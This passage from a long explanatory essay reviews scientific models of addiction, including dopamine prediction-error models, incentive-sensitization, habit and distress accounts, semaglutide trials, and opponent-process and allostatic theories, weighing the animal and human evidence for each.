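A simple case, with no discounting and nothing of value after the reward, shows what the floor does. Suppose the learning rate is again 0.1 and the drug has a natural reward of 10 and a surge of 2. The first error is 12, so the value rises to 1.2. It reaches 10 after about 17 doses. The natural reward is now fully expected, but the floor keeps the error at 2, so each further dose adds 0.2. The value keeps rising for as long as the doses continue, reaching 20 after another 50 doses and 30 after 50 more.

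Without the floor, the surge would just make the drug a slightly larger reward, and the value would settle at 12.

| Deliveries | Natural reward of 10 | Drug with surge of 2, no floor | Drug with surge of 2 and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 17 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 67 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| 117 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 30.0 |

An agent that learns this way still picks each option in proportion to its value, so it can choose a large enough alternative over the drug at any stage. In Redish's simulations, the drug had a natural reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. Agents with more experience of the drug chose it more often over the same alternative. Higher costs made agents choose both kinds of reward less often, but the drop was about half as steep for the drug. The model therefore implies that costs and alternatives still matter to drug users, though less with each dose.

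Redish calls addiction in this model "inherently irrational", because the agent ends up choosing a smaller reward over larger ones. However, the agent has only one set of values and always acts on them. It overestimates the drug but never uses it against its own judgement. Explaining why someone pours a drink while thinking it a mistake requires a different model.

Redish also thought it "highly unlikely" that value could grow without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated drug use. As one remedy, he multiplied all rewards and surges by a factor that shrinks by 1% with each dose. In the example above, the drug's value would then level off at about 26. That is still far more than its natural reward of 10 justifies, so the error remains even when growth is limited.

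### Do drug cues escape blocking?

According to the model, drugs should prevent an effect called blocking. If an animal already knows that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to appear with the tone, the animal learns little about the light because the tone leaves no prediction error to learn from. If drugs always produce an error, an animal should keep learning about every new cue that comes with the drug. In the example above, the light would gain 0.2 per dose even though the tone had already reached 10. This could help explain why so many different things remind drug users of the drug.

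*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested the prediction in rodents that gave themselves cocaine. Blocking occurred, as it does with food. This is a serious problem for the model, which Redish built mainly on assumptions about cocaine.

Jaffe and colleagues thought nicotine might be a fairer test, because it strengthens the bursts of firing that seem to carry the error. They trained 134 male rats with either nicotine or food, and later let them press a lever that turned on the second cue. Among rats trained with food, those that already knew the first cue made 59% of their presses on that lever, compared with 69% for those that didn't, so blocking had occurred. Among rats trained with nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%.

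Jaffe and colleagues concluded that nicotine escapes blocking, but the result is hard to interpret. Neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue at a rate reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. If the rats learned almost nothing about that cue even without blocking, there was no learning for blocking to prevent. The stronger claim rests on the seven rats that responded most to the first nicotine cue. They pressed for the second cue 74% of the time, compared with 91% for the first. That drop was not statistically significant, but with seven rats a real drop could easily be missed.

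Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested whether a smaller dose than expected still raises a drug's value. Animals pressed a lever less when the cocaine reward was smaller than they expected, which suggests that a drug can produce a negative error. If the error couldn't fall below the surge, even the smaller dose should have raised the drug's value a little.

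The model does better on another prediction, that an experienced user should get two dopamine signals, one from the cue and one from the drug. Redish cites an experiment that found both in rats trained with cocaine. *Disordered gambling* agrees about the animal evidence but describes the human tests as more equivocal. This is a weak test of the model, because cocaine blocks the transporter whether or not the user expects it, so dopamine should rise a second time even if the model is wrong. The model also requires the brain to treat that rise as an error, and the blocking experiment suggests that it doesn't.

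### Do dopamine neurons respond more to drug cues?

If a drug's value keeps climbing, dopamine neurons should respond much more strongly to a cue for the drug than to a cue for food or water. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested this by recording the same neurons' responses to both kinds of cue. They used remifentanil, a short-acting opioid that can be given many times in one session.

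In the first experiment, rats heard one tone before sugar water, another with an infusion of remifentanil, and a third that predicted nothing. The researchers recorded 21 dopamine neurons and found no significant difference between their responses to the sugar and drug tones in the half-second after each tone began. The drug dose was large enough to motivate the rats, which later worked harder for remifentanil than for sugar when each successive reward took more lever presses.

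The second experiment compared water alone with the same water plus remifentanil. The rats went to the correct feeder faster and more reliably when they heard the drug cue. But their neurons responded only slightly more to that cue than to the water cue, and the difference also appeared in rats given saline instead of the drug. Drug exposure had a broader effect, with neurons firing more at rest and responding more strongly to nearly everything in the task, including the lever and the water. One drug-exposed rat showed no special interest in the drug cue, and its neurons resembled those of rats that had never had the drug.

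Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids increase the response to rewards and cues in general, at least in places where the animal has used the drug. This would fit the finding that most laboratory animals choose food or company over a drug, which is hard to explain if the drug's value eventually exceeds that of every other reward. It also fits a side effect of dopamine-boosting medicines, which can lead some patients to compulsively pursue rewards unrelated to the medicine.

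The experiments have limits. Nearly all the rats were male, and each sound had a fixed meaning, so some sounds may have been more noticeable than others. The researchers recorded the firing of neurons, but the amount of dopamine released further along can vary independently of firing. A defender of Redish's model could also argue that the rats had too little of the drug for its value to rise far above that of other rewards. That is possible, but the drug had already changed both the neurons and the rats' behaviour, and the researchers didn't find the specific difference the model requires.

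Studies of direct stimulation are also evidence against unlimited growth. Lehmann and colleagues cite evidence that rats working for laser stimulation of their dopamine neurons settled at a stable rate, well below the maximum. Olds's rats also pressed a lever at steady rates for months.

Some evidence suggests that cocaine weakens the error signal for ordinary rewards. NIDA's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) describes research in which dopamine neurons in rats with a history of cocaine use did not fire less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Their response to unexpected rewards was also weaker and badly timed. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles to Evaluate Which Behaviors Will Be Rewarding* similarly reports that people who had used cocaine took more risks in a game and that their brains responded less to surprising outcomes. The human study measured people only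 once, so the difference may have existed before they used cocaine. The effect may also not occur with all drugs, because neurons in Lehmann's rats still responded normally to a missing sugar reward after opioids.

A user with a weak error signal might be slow to learn that a choice has turned out badly, or that something else has become more rewarding. That could keep drug use going without making the drug seem any more valuable. This corruption is less dramatic than the kind Redish proposed, but so far it has better support, at least for cocaine.

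### Adding layers of control

The original model also has difficulty explaining gambling. *Disordered gambling* points out that the model seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction, because only drugs produce a surge chemically. Later models have tried to cover more kinds of behavior. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, describe addiction more broadly as a failure of the decision-making system. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) added a reward threshold that rises with long-term use, to represent the brain's loss of sensitivity.

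*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) offers an explanation of why people use a drug while judging it a mistake. Its model divides decisions into levels. When the teacher decides whether to open a bottle of wine, the top level might compare a drink with a clear head for tomorrow's class, while lower levels would handle going to the kitchen and reaching for the bottle. Each level learns partly from the value that the level above assigns to the same plan, and the drug's dopamine surge adds to that value each time it passes down. The top level can therefore judge the drug a poor choice while the habits at the bottom favour it.

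Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added delay discounting to this kind of model. Leaving the discounting out for a moment, the error at each level is roughly

δ = value from the level above − value at this level + D

This model sets no minimum on the learning signal, so values don't grow forever. Learning at a level stops when its value exceeds the value at the level above by D, the size of the drug's surge. If D is 3, a drug plan worth 5 at the top level would be worth 8 at the middle level and 11 at the bottom. For a natural reward, D is zero, so the value is the same at all three levels.

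Discounting makes this harder because one decision at the top can take several steps at the bottom. If every step reduced the value by the same proportion, the levels would give even food different values. Palod and colleagues avoided this by discounting less per step at the lower levels. One step at the top keeps 90% of a reward's value, each of the two matching steps in the middle keeps about 95%, and each of the four at the bottom keeps about 97%. A food reward of 10 was then worth 9 at every level, or 8.1 if it came one top-level step later.

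The simulated agent then chose between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 followed by a punishment of 10. It chose the drug more often when a lower level was in control, and also when it discounted more steeply. When the food arrived one step later than the drug, an agent controlled by the lower levels always preferred the drug, however steeply it discounted.

This model is the clearest formal version of the claim that a reward signal can drive behaviour against a person's own valuation. It shows that the conflict is possible in a learning system without any value growing to infinity. But some of the result follows directly from the set-up. The punishment comes after the drug, so an agent that cares less about later events will mind it less. Palod and colleagues chose the size of the surge by scaling up the one in an earlier model, and they fixed which level was in control during each simulation.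 They did not fit the model to data from drug users. Whether habits take over in human addiction is therefore still an open question, because the simulations were set up with the assumption that they do.

Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, note that human studies have not convincingly shown that habits dominate in addiction. They propose a partly goal-directed system that stores a prediction of which situations will follow the current one. After years of the same behaviour, the prediction becomes rigid, and resisting the usual reward becomes especially difficult. Because this mechanism doesn't require a chemical surge, it could apply to gambling as well as to drinking and smoking.

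### Is dopamine a prediction error at all?

All the models that add a drug surge to δ assume that dopamine carries a prediction error about reward. Many experiments support this, but researchers increasingly dispute how much of dopamine's role it captures. For instance, Robinson and Berridge hold in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that dopamine mainly produces "wanting". Lehmann and colleagues discuss another alternative, ANCCR, in which a burst of dopamine marks an event as important enough to look for its cause. On this view too, a drug could make the events before it seem more important, but their importance could level off even if the drug kept releasing dopamine.

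In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the learning signal is itself rewarding. During natural error signals, dopamine neurons usually fire about 10 to 20 times a second. The researchers used a laser to stimulate these neurons at 20 pulses a second in six rats and at 50 in another five. All the rats could press one lever for the laser and another for sugar pellets. When a single press was enough, both groups pressed for the laser. As the number of presses required rose to an average of ten, the rats with the faster pulses kept working for the laser about as hard as for food, while those with the slower pulses largely stopped working for it but still worked for the pellets.

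The slower pulses could still affect learning, however. In another nine rats, Millard and colleagues delivered them just as the food arrived during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about a second cue that they would normally have ignored. They responded less to this cue after the researchers made the food it predicted unappealing, which shows that they had learned which food to expect.

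The groups were small, and the rats did poke their noses into a hole many times for the slower pulses when each poke earned one. Still, the results suggest that dopamine at roughly its natural rate can teach an animal what leads to what without the animal finding it worth much effort. A drug that only imitated the natural learning signal might produce strong associations but little drug-seeking. To become a goal itself, the drug might have to push dopamine well beyond its normal range or do something else that the animal finds rewarding.

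## Can a drug be wanted without being liked?

Older accounts of addiction held that people start taking a drug for pleasure and carry on to avoid withdrawal. That is a poor fit for nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and for cocaine, whose withdrawal is fairly mild. It also doesn't explain why many people return to a drug months after withdrawal has ended. To fill these gaps, Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory in 1993. It has three steps:

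1. In some people, repeated drug use with breaks in between makes the dopamine system more reactive, so the same dose releases more dopamine than before. This is sensitization, the opposite of tolerance.
2. Sensitization lasts for months or years after the person stops using the drug.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking".

If all this is right, the urge to take a drug can keep growing even though the user enjoys it no more than before. The sensitized system reacts strongly to the drug and to things associated with it, rather than being overactive all the time, so the urge comes in bursts. If the teacher with the bottle of wine became sensitized to alcohol, she might not think about wine all day, then feel a sudden urge as she passed the shop where she buys it. She could feel that urge without expecting the wine to taste any better than it did last year.

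In Redish's model, the brain learns too high a value for the drug, whereas in Robinson and Berridge's theory, a user can know exactly how good the drug will be and still want it too much. Their theory therefore explains more directly how someone can act against their own valuation. Robinson and Berridge apply it only to some users. They accept that many people take drugs to fit in, to enjoy themselves or to feel less anxious, and may be able to stop when they choose. They estimate that even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted.

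### Taking dopamine away

In the 1980s most researchers, including Robinson and Berridge, thought that dopamine caused pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues therefore expected a drug that blocks dopamine receptors to make rats lick their lips less at sweet tastes, but it made no difference. They then injected a toxin that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of "liking" it.

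Two further results suggest that the lip-licking was not a fixed reflex. After the researchers trained the rats to associate the taste with illness, the rats gaped and shook their heads at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine made them lick their lips more at a different sweet taste. So with almost no dopamine, the rats could enjoy sugar and learn to dislike it, but they would not go and get it.

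This is strong evidence about sugar, but the same claim is harder to test for drugs because researchers have to rely on what people report. Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which lowering people's dopamine reduced how much they said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, also gave normal ratings to sugar and chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about rewards in general.

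The methylphenidate study by Manza and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this view, because more people felt high when dopamine rose quickly. Feeling high may not be the same as pleasure, and methylphenidate also acts on noradrenaline. Still, dopamine seems less clearly separate from pleasure for drugs than for milkshakes.

### A dose that feels like nothing

On one day of a laboratory study, cocaine users could press one button for intravenous saline and another for a dose of cocaine too low to produce any pleasure, arousal or detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and gave only saline, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Marian Fischman, who ran the study, recalled that they often insisted they had been trying the two equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine that they described as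 placebo, but would not work for an actual placebo.

Robinson and Berridge see these as cases of "wanting" without either pleasure or a conscious desire for the drug. The results show that a drug can be a reinforcer even when the user notices no effect, but they are weaker evidence for "wanting" as the theory describes it. Reinforcement alone could make people press the cocaine button more often, without any special pull towards cocaine. The other button offered only saline, so the users gave up nothing they valued by choosing cocaine, unlike someone who spends the rent on it.

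### When a medicine creates new urges

People with untreated Parkinson's disease are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. This changes for some patients when they take dopamine agonists, medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that up to 45% of patients on modern agonists may have strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex.

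Other patients come to crave L-dopa, a medicine that the brain converts into dopamine. They take much more than their doctors prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Studies have found that the craving can continue, or even grow stronger, just after a dose, though early reports assumed that it came only as the drug wore off. These patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than others who take it.

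This is probably the best human evidence that dopamine can create a strong desire. Doctors prescribed these medicines to help patients move, and the patients had not sought out a drug. However, the 45% figure is an upper estimate and covers urges as well as addictions.

It is less clear whether sensitization explains the urges. In brain scans taken as patients looked at images related to addiction, L-dopa released more dopamine in those with these problems than in other patients. Among those who overused L-dopa, the amount released correlated with how compulsively they wanted the medicine, but not with how much they liked it. But the scans took place after the problems had begun, so these patients may always have released more dopamine.

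### How often does liking disappear?

In an extreme case, researchers got rats to want something that only hurt them. They used a laser to stimulate neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, when the rats encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other.

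Such extreme cases do not seem to be common in people. A ten-year study followed people who misused alcohol. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, but their liking for it stayed high. Robinson and Berridge agree that there is little evidence that pleasure usually declines in addiction. They accept some blame for the impression that their theory requires a decline, because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed one.

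The people Kennett and colleagues interviewed did say that the pleasure had faded, but they were looking back over many years and may have remembered the early days as better than they were. So most addicted people probably come to want the drug more than they like it, while still liking it. This makes the choice account more plausible than the experiments on shocked rats might suggest, because someone who still enjoys drinking has an ordinary reason to drink.

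### Does sensitization happen in people?

Most of the evidence for sensitization comes from rats and mice. Some brain scans of addicted people suggest the opposite, showing fewer dopamine receptors or weaker dopamine release. Robinson and Berridge reply that the loss of receptors may result from heavy drug use rather than cause it. They also argue that many studies tested people at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

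Timing matters because tolerance can hide sensitization for days or weeks after someone stops taking a drug. Rats that had taken cocaine for at least six hours a day showed sensitization when researchers tested them 30 days later. Place also matters because people and animals react less to a drug where they don't expect to get it. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving until a long flight is nearly over. One study found a sensitized dopamine response in cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment, while another study without the equipment did not.

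These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute, since a defender could blame almost any negative scan on the timing or the setting. A better test would be to scan the same people with and without their usual equipment, some weeks after they had stopped using the drug, and predict which of them would relapse.

The role of craving is also in dispute. Some people relapse without any strong craving, though we might expect craving to come first if "wanting" drives addiction. A meta-analysis cited by Robinson and Berridge found that a one-unit increase in measures of craving and of response to drug cues more than doubled the odds of later use or relapse. But Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, points out that people with more severe dependence don't reliably react more to drug cues. These findings could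 both be true if craving affects when a person uses a drug but has little to do with how severe the addiction is.

Robinson and Berridge attribute relapse without craving to "wanting" that the person isn't aware of. This risks making the theory fit any relapse, unless the "wanting" can be detected independently of the relapse. One possible sign is attention, since drug cues tend to draw the gaze of addicted people. In one study, heroin users who showed this tendency more strongly were more likely to relapse within three months.

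### Does the theory cover opioids?

The original evidence came mainly from stimulants such as amphetamine and cocaine, and critics doubt that heroin works the same way. In one study, people addicted to heroin felt euphoric after a 50 mg dose, but scans showed no rise in dopamine in the striatum. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that the theory covers opioids, but they admit that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

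An opioid raised dopamine in two scanning studies but not in two others, and a fifth found a possible fall. In the two studies that found no change, the participants had used heroin for about a decade and had taken methadone, an opioid used in treatment, only 24 hours earlier, so tolerance may have hidden the effect. The studies that found a rise gave remifentanil or morphine to people who were not dependent on opioids. Morphine changed the scan signal by only 8–9%, but the scans are insensitive, and Robinson and Berridge estimate that dopamine may have risen about fivefold.

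The heroin study supports one part of the theory. If people can feel euphoric without a measurable rise in dopamine, their pleasure probably doesn't depend on one. But the study calls into question whether dopamine is what makes people "want" heroin.

Animal studies raise the same doubt. Destroying part of rats' dopamine system made them take less cocaine but had little effect on how much of an opioid they took. Robinson and Berridge reply that the damage was often too small. The rats lost 17% of their dopamine in one study and 50–70% in another, whereas animals can behave fairly normally until they have lost 80–90%. In more recent experiments, silencing dopamine neurons did reduce heroin use. But if the early damage was too small to matter, it would probably not have reduced cocaine use either, and Robinson and Berridge say the reasons for this difference are not well understood. Dopamine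 probably contributes to the desire for opioids, but less than to the desire for cocaine.

Robinson and Berridge know of no experiment on whether repeated opioid use sensitizes dopamine release in people. In rats, the pattern of use seems to matter. In one experiment, some rats could take fentanyl throughout a six-hour session, while others could take it for only five minutes in every half hour. The rats with breaks took less fentanyl in total, but their motivation to get it rose more and stayed higher. This favours sensitization over withdrawal as the explanation, because rats that take less should have less withdrawal to avoid. Studies with heroin are less clear, because rats with breaks sometimes took more of it overall.

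Even if opioids sensitize the dopamine system, this doesn't explain why someone would come to want heroin in particular. In Lehmann's rats, opioids strengthened the response of dopamine neurons even to water. Robinson and Berridge think that "wanting" becomes focused on one target with experience, but they acknowledge that very little research has examined how this happens.

### Could it be habit instead?

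Habit theories offer another explanation of why people keep using a drug that is no longer worth it to them. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* describes a habit as an action that a situation triggers whether or not the person still wants the outcome. The teacher might come home, put down her bag and pour a glass of wine without considering whether she wants one.

Researchers test for habits by making a reward less attractive. They teach an animal or a person that two actions earn different rewards, such as food and a drug, and then devalue one reward, for instance by giving the subject as much of it as they want. They then offer both actions again without delivering or announcing any rewards, so that the subject can't learn from the test itself. A subject pursuing a goal should now choose the action for the devalued reward less often, while one acting from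 habit should choose it as often as before.

In four of the better-designed animal experiments, animals kept seeking the drug after it had lost its value, while food seeking declined. In people, however, eight of the 11 tests Hogarth counted found no sign that drug users, or the more dependent among them, relied more on habit. For example, smokers who could earn points for tobacco or chocolate chose tobacco less often after they had smoked, read health warnings or taken nicotine through the nose.

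In the other three tests, the drug users who seemed to act from habit also knew less about how the task worked, so they may simply have been paying less attention. Habit could explain why they knew less about outcomes. But in all three tests they also knew less about which action went with which signal, and a habit should leave that knowledge intact.

These tests may understate the role of habit because they mostly measure actions that people have only just learned in a laboratory. The results may be a poor guide to the behaviour of someone who has lit a cigarette after every meal for 20 years. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie described telling a visitor that the apple he had just finished was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, without noticing that he was smoking until the visitor pointed it out.

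However, habits like this depend on the person not paying attention. Berridge and the philosopher Richard Holton argue in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* that addicted people are in most danger when they are thinking about the drug, and that they often take it fully aware of what they are doing. Getting an illegal drug can also take a lot of planning. Someone who uses heroin may have to find money each day, work out who is selling and negotiate a price, often in difficult circumstances. Yesterday's routine won't work if the usual dealer has gone. This seems to rule out habit as a complete explanation of addiction to illegal drugs. The objection is weaker for a drinker who has alcohol at home, or for the last few movements of lighting a cigarette.

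In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Andreas Heinz and colleagues question the strict division between habits and goals because the brain areas behind them overlap. Ersche (2024) defends habit theory against Heinz and colleagues in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, arguing that they neglect what addiction has in common with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### Hogarth's alternative: distress

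Hogarth thinks that addicted people take a drug because they expect it to be worth taking at that moment, especially when they feel bad. In one experiment, smokers learned to earn points for tobacco and food, then smoked as much as they wanted. The researchers put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less often than before. In the bad-mood group, the smokers who reported feeling worse chose it more often, even though they had just smoked. In a second experiment, drinkers read a positive or negative statement before each choice. The negative statements led those who drank to cope with negative feelings to choose alcohol more often.

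These experiments show that low mood can make a drug more attractive, at least to some people. But the smoking result depends on the smokers whose mood fell, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. Several studies have also found no link between how dependent people are on alcohol and how much a bad mood increases their motivation to drink. Hogarth therefore argues that this effect occurs mainly in people who have psychiatric symptoms or use drugs to cope. Many surveys have linked trauma, depression or anxiety to drug problems through the use of drugs to cope, but most questioned people only once, so they can't show which came first.

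Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but they doubt that this is the main problem in addiction, because many relapses happen without distress. They also hold that stress strengthens "wanting", so their theory predicts much the same results in Hogarth's experiments. The two views differ on whether people choose a drug about as often as its expected benefits would justify, as Hogarth's implies, or whether some people choose it more often than that, as Robinson and Berridge's implies. Researchers could test this by asking people how much better they expect the drug to make them feel and comparing their answers with their choices. The low-dose cocaine study comes closest to such a test, since the users chose a dose they said they expected nothing from, but the stakes were too low to settle the matter.

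Holton and Berridge offer a different argument against explaining addiction as ordinary choice. People who have been through withdrawal no longer have to fear it, and they know better than anyone the harm addiction does. If they chose in the ordinary way, they should be the least likely to take the drug again, yet they are much more likely to take it than people who never started. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who never tried the drug might enjoy it less, have less reason to escape their lives or have no friends who use it.

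### What trials of appetite drugs add

A medicine that reduced craving without reducing pleasure would help test the theory. Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for obesity and diabetes, might be one. It imitates GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite, and some patients have noticed that they also lose interest in alcohol.

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults who were not seeking treatment. Semaglutide reduced weekly craving and the number of drinks they had on days they drank. It did not reduce the number of days they drank, and its effect on average drinks per day across the whole period was not statistically significant.

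*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of 108 people who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. They all received cognitive behavioural therapy, along with either semaglutide or placebo. Over 26 weeks, the share of days with heavy drinking fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo, a difference of 13.7 points after adjusting for how much people drank at the start.

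Craving and drinking did not always change together. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) describes a trial of semaglutide tablets in which everyday craving and heavy drinking fell, but craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory did not fall significantly. In an earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, the brain's response to alcohol cues weakened, but heavy drinking did not fall overall. Both results fit poorly with a theory in which cues trigger the "wanting" that leads to drinking, although this wanting may be hard to produce in a laboratory. Semaglutide may also work in ways that have little to do with reward. Singh and Das note that people might drink less because they feel full or sick.

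Hendershot and colleagues also observed people drinking. Participants could earn money by delaying their favourite drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Semaglutide did not affect whether they drank or how long they waited, but those who drank consumed less. If it had mainly weakened the urge to start drinking, we would expect people to wait longer or drink on fewer days. The results fit at least as well with semaglutide making drinks less enjoyable or more filling, though a first drink can also increase the "wanting" for a second, so reduced wanting could still explain them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask people how much they enjoyed each drink and how much they wanted the next.

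## How do tolerance and dependence change the reasons for taking a drug?

Regular use changes both what a drug does for people and how they feel without it, which gives regular users reasons to take it that a first-time user doesn't have. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory partly because they thought one of these reasons, avoiding withdrawal, explained too little about addiction. From the outside, these reasons can look much like sensitized "wanting", since both can keep someone using a drug that gives no more pleasure than it used to.

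### A response and its counter-response

In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974), the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain automatically damps strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant. They described two processes. The *a* process is the direct response to a stimulus. It starts and stops quickly, and stays about the same however often the stimulus recurs. It triggers a *b* process, which pushes feelings in the opposite direction. The *b* process starts and fades slowly, but with repetition it grows stronger, starts sooner and lasts longer. A person's feeling at any moment is *a* minus *b*.

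Suppose a drug produces an *a* process of 10. At first the *b* process might only reach 3, so the feeling peaks near 10, settles at 7, and drops to −3 when the drug wears off. After months of use, *b* might reach 9. The feeling then settles at 1, drops to −9 when the drug wears off, and takes much longer to recover. The stronger *b* process explains both the weaker effect, which is tolerance, and the deeper, longer low, which is withdrawal.

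The clearest measurements were of heart rates in dogs given electric shocks. The first shocks raised some dogs' heart rates by 150 beats a minute. When a shock ended, the rate often fell 20 or 30 beats below its resting level and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shocks barely raised the rate, but when they ended it sometimes fell by more than 50 beats and took two to five minutes to recover. For opioids, Solomon and Corbit relied on descriptions of users, who lost the initial rush after several weeks and had longer and more painful withdrawal.

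Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, argued that the motive for taking a drug therefore shifts from gaining pleasure to ending discomfort. The discomfort would pass if the user waited, but another dose ends it sooner. That dose also strengthens the *b* process, which makes the next withdrawal worse.

The timing of doses should matter too. In an experiment that Solomon describes, ducklings saw a moving substitute for their mother for twelve periods of 30 seconds, and a researcher timed their distress calls whenever it disappeared. With one-minute gaps, the calls increased until they filled about three-quarters of the minute after each disappearance. With five-minute gaps, they didn't increase, although the ducklings had seen the object for as long. If drugs work in the same way, someone who drinks only on Fridays might never develop much of a *b* process.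 Solomon's laboratory had only begun to test this with morphine in rats.

Breaks between doses seem to strengthen sensitization, at least in rats. Someone who takes a drug in widely spaced binges could therefore avoid most withdrawal and still come to "want" the drug more.

The theory's weakness is that it doesn't specify in advance what the opposite of a feeling is. Solomon and Corbit say researchers should find out by watching what happens when the stimulus stops. By that rule, the opposite of love is grief, because people feel grief when someone they love dies. This makes the theory easy to apply to almost anything, including saunas and parachute jumps, but hard to refute without an independent measure of the *b* process.

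### Stress and a falling baseline

The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues have looked for the *b* process in the brain since the 1990s. They propose two kinds of change. First, the cells that respond to the drug adapt to counteract it, which makes the reward system less responsive. Second, strong activation of the reward system also triggers stress circuits in the extended amygdala, a group of connected regions deep in the brain. These circuits use chemical messengers such as CRF, which helps start the body's stress response, and dynorphin, a natural opioid that lowers dopamine release and tends to make animals and people feel worse.

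Marchette, Vendruscolo and Koob (2025), in *The Dynorphin/-Opioid Receptor System at the Interface of Hyperalgesia/Hyperkatifeia and Addiction*, use "hyperkatifeia" for the emotional side of withdrawal, which includes low mood, anxiety, irritability and poor sleep. They think it does more than bodily symptoms to keep people using opioids. In heroin-dependent patients, naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, worsened both mood and bodily symptoms, especially at higher doses. Long-term opioid use also makes people more sensitive to pain. Patients taking methadone tolerated pain less well just before a dose than just after it, as expected if each dose temporarily masked the body's opposing response to the drug.

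In Solomon and Corbit's theory, people return to their usual mood if they wait long enough. Koob's account adds that repeated use lowers that usual mood. *Transition to drug addiction* (Ahmed and Koob, 2005) calls this an "allostatic" decrease in reward function, meaning that the body settles at a new level instead of returning to the old one. Abstinence then feels bad in itself, possibly for a long time. Marchette and colleagues cite a study of formerly opioid-dependent patients who still had abnormal emotional responses to unpleasant stimuli after 6 to 38 months of abstinence. But those patients may have differed from other people before they took opioids.

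The evidence on CRF is also less clear than the account suggests. Robinson and Berridge point out that pleasant food releases CRF in the amygdala too. Stimulating CRF signals in some brain regions made rats work harder for food or drugs, and the rats, if anything, sought out the stimulation rather than avoiding it. CRF may therefore sometimes strengthen "wanting" without causing distress.

### Does dopamine function fall or become over-reactive?

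Koob's account implies that the dopamine system becomes less active in addiction, while sensitization implies that it over-reacts to drugs and their cues. The first view is common in advice to the public. Williams (2025) explains in *Why our brains are wired for addiction* that repeated surges of dopamine lead the brain to reduce the number and sensitivity of its dopamine receptors. The Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke tells Williams that people then "use more just to feel normal".

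The main evidence comes from scans that show fewer available D2 receptors, a common type of dopamine receptor, in addicted people. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) notes that monkeys also lose these receptors after long access to cocaine. This suggests that the drug can cause the loss, but Robinson and Berridge already accept that. Studies in rats and in people have not found the loss consistently. Resting dopamine levels also did not fall in rats whose cocaine use had escalated.

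Keramati and colleagues cite a study in which people with fewer available D2 receptors found a stimulant more pleasant, so having fewer receptors may not make drugs less enjoyable.

The two views may partly describe different moments. Robinson and Berridge point out that many studies finding fewer receptors also found strong responses to drug cues in the same people. Dopamine may also be low in the first days of withdrawal and over-reactive later. *Extended Amygdala CRF Projections to Striatal Striosomes Potentiate Dopamine Suppression* (2026) proposes a pathway by which stress neurons could reduce dopamine release during fentanyl withdrawal. Craving is often stronger after a month of abstinence than in the first few days, when withdrawal is at its worst.

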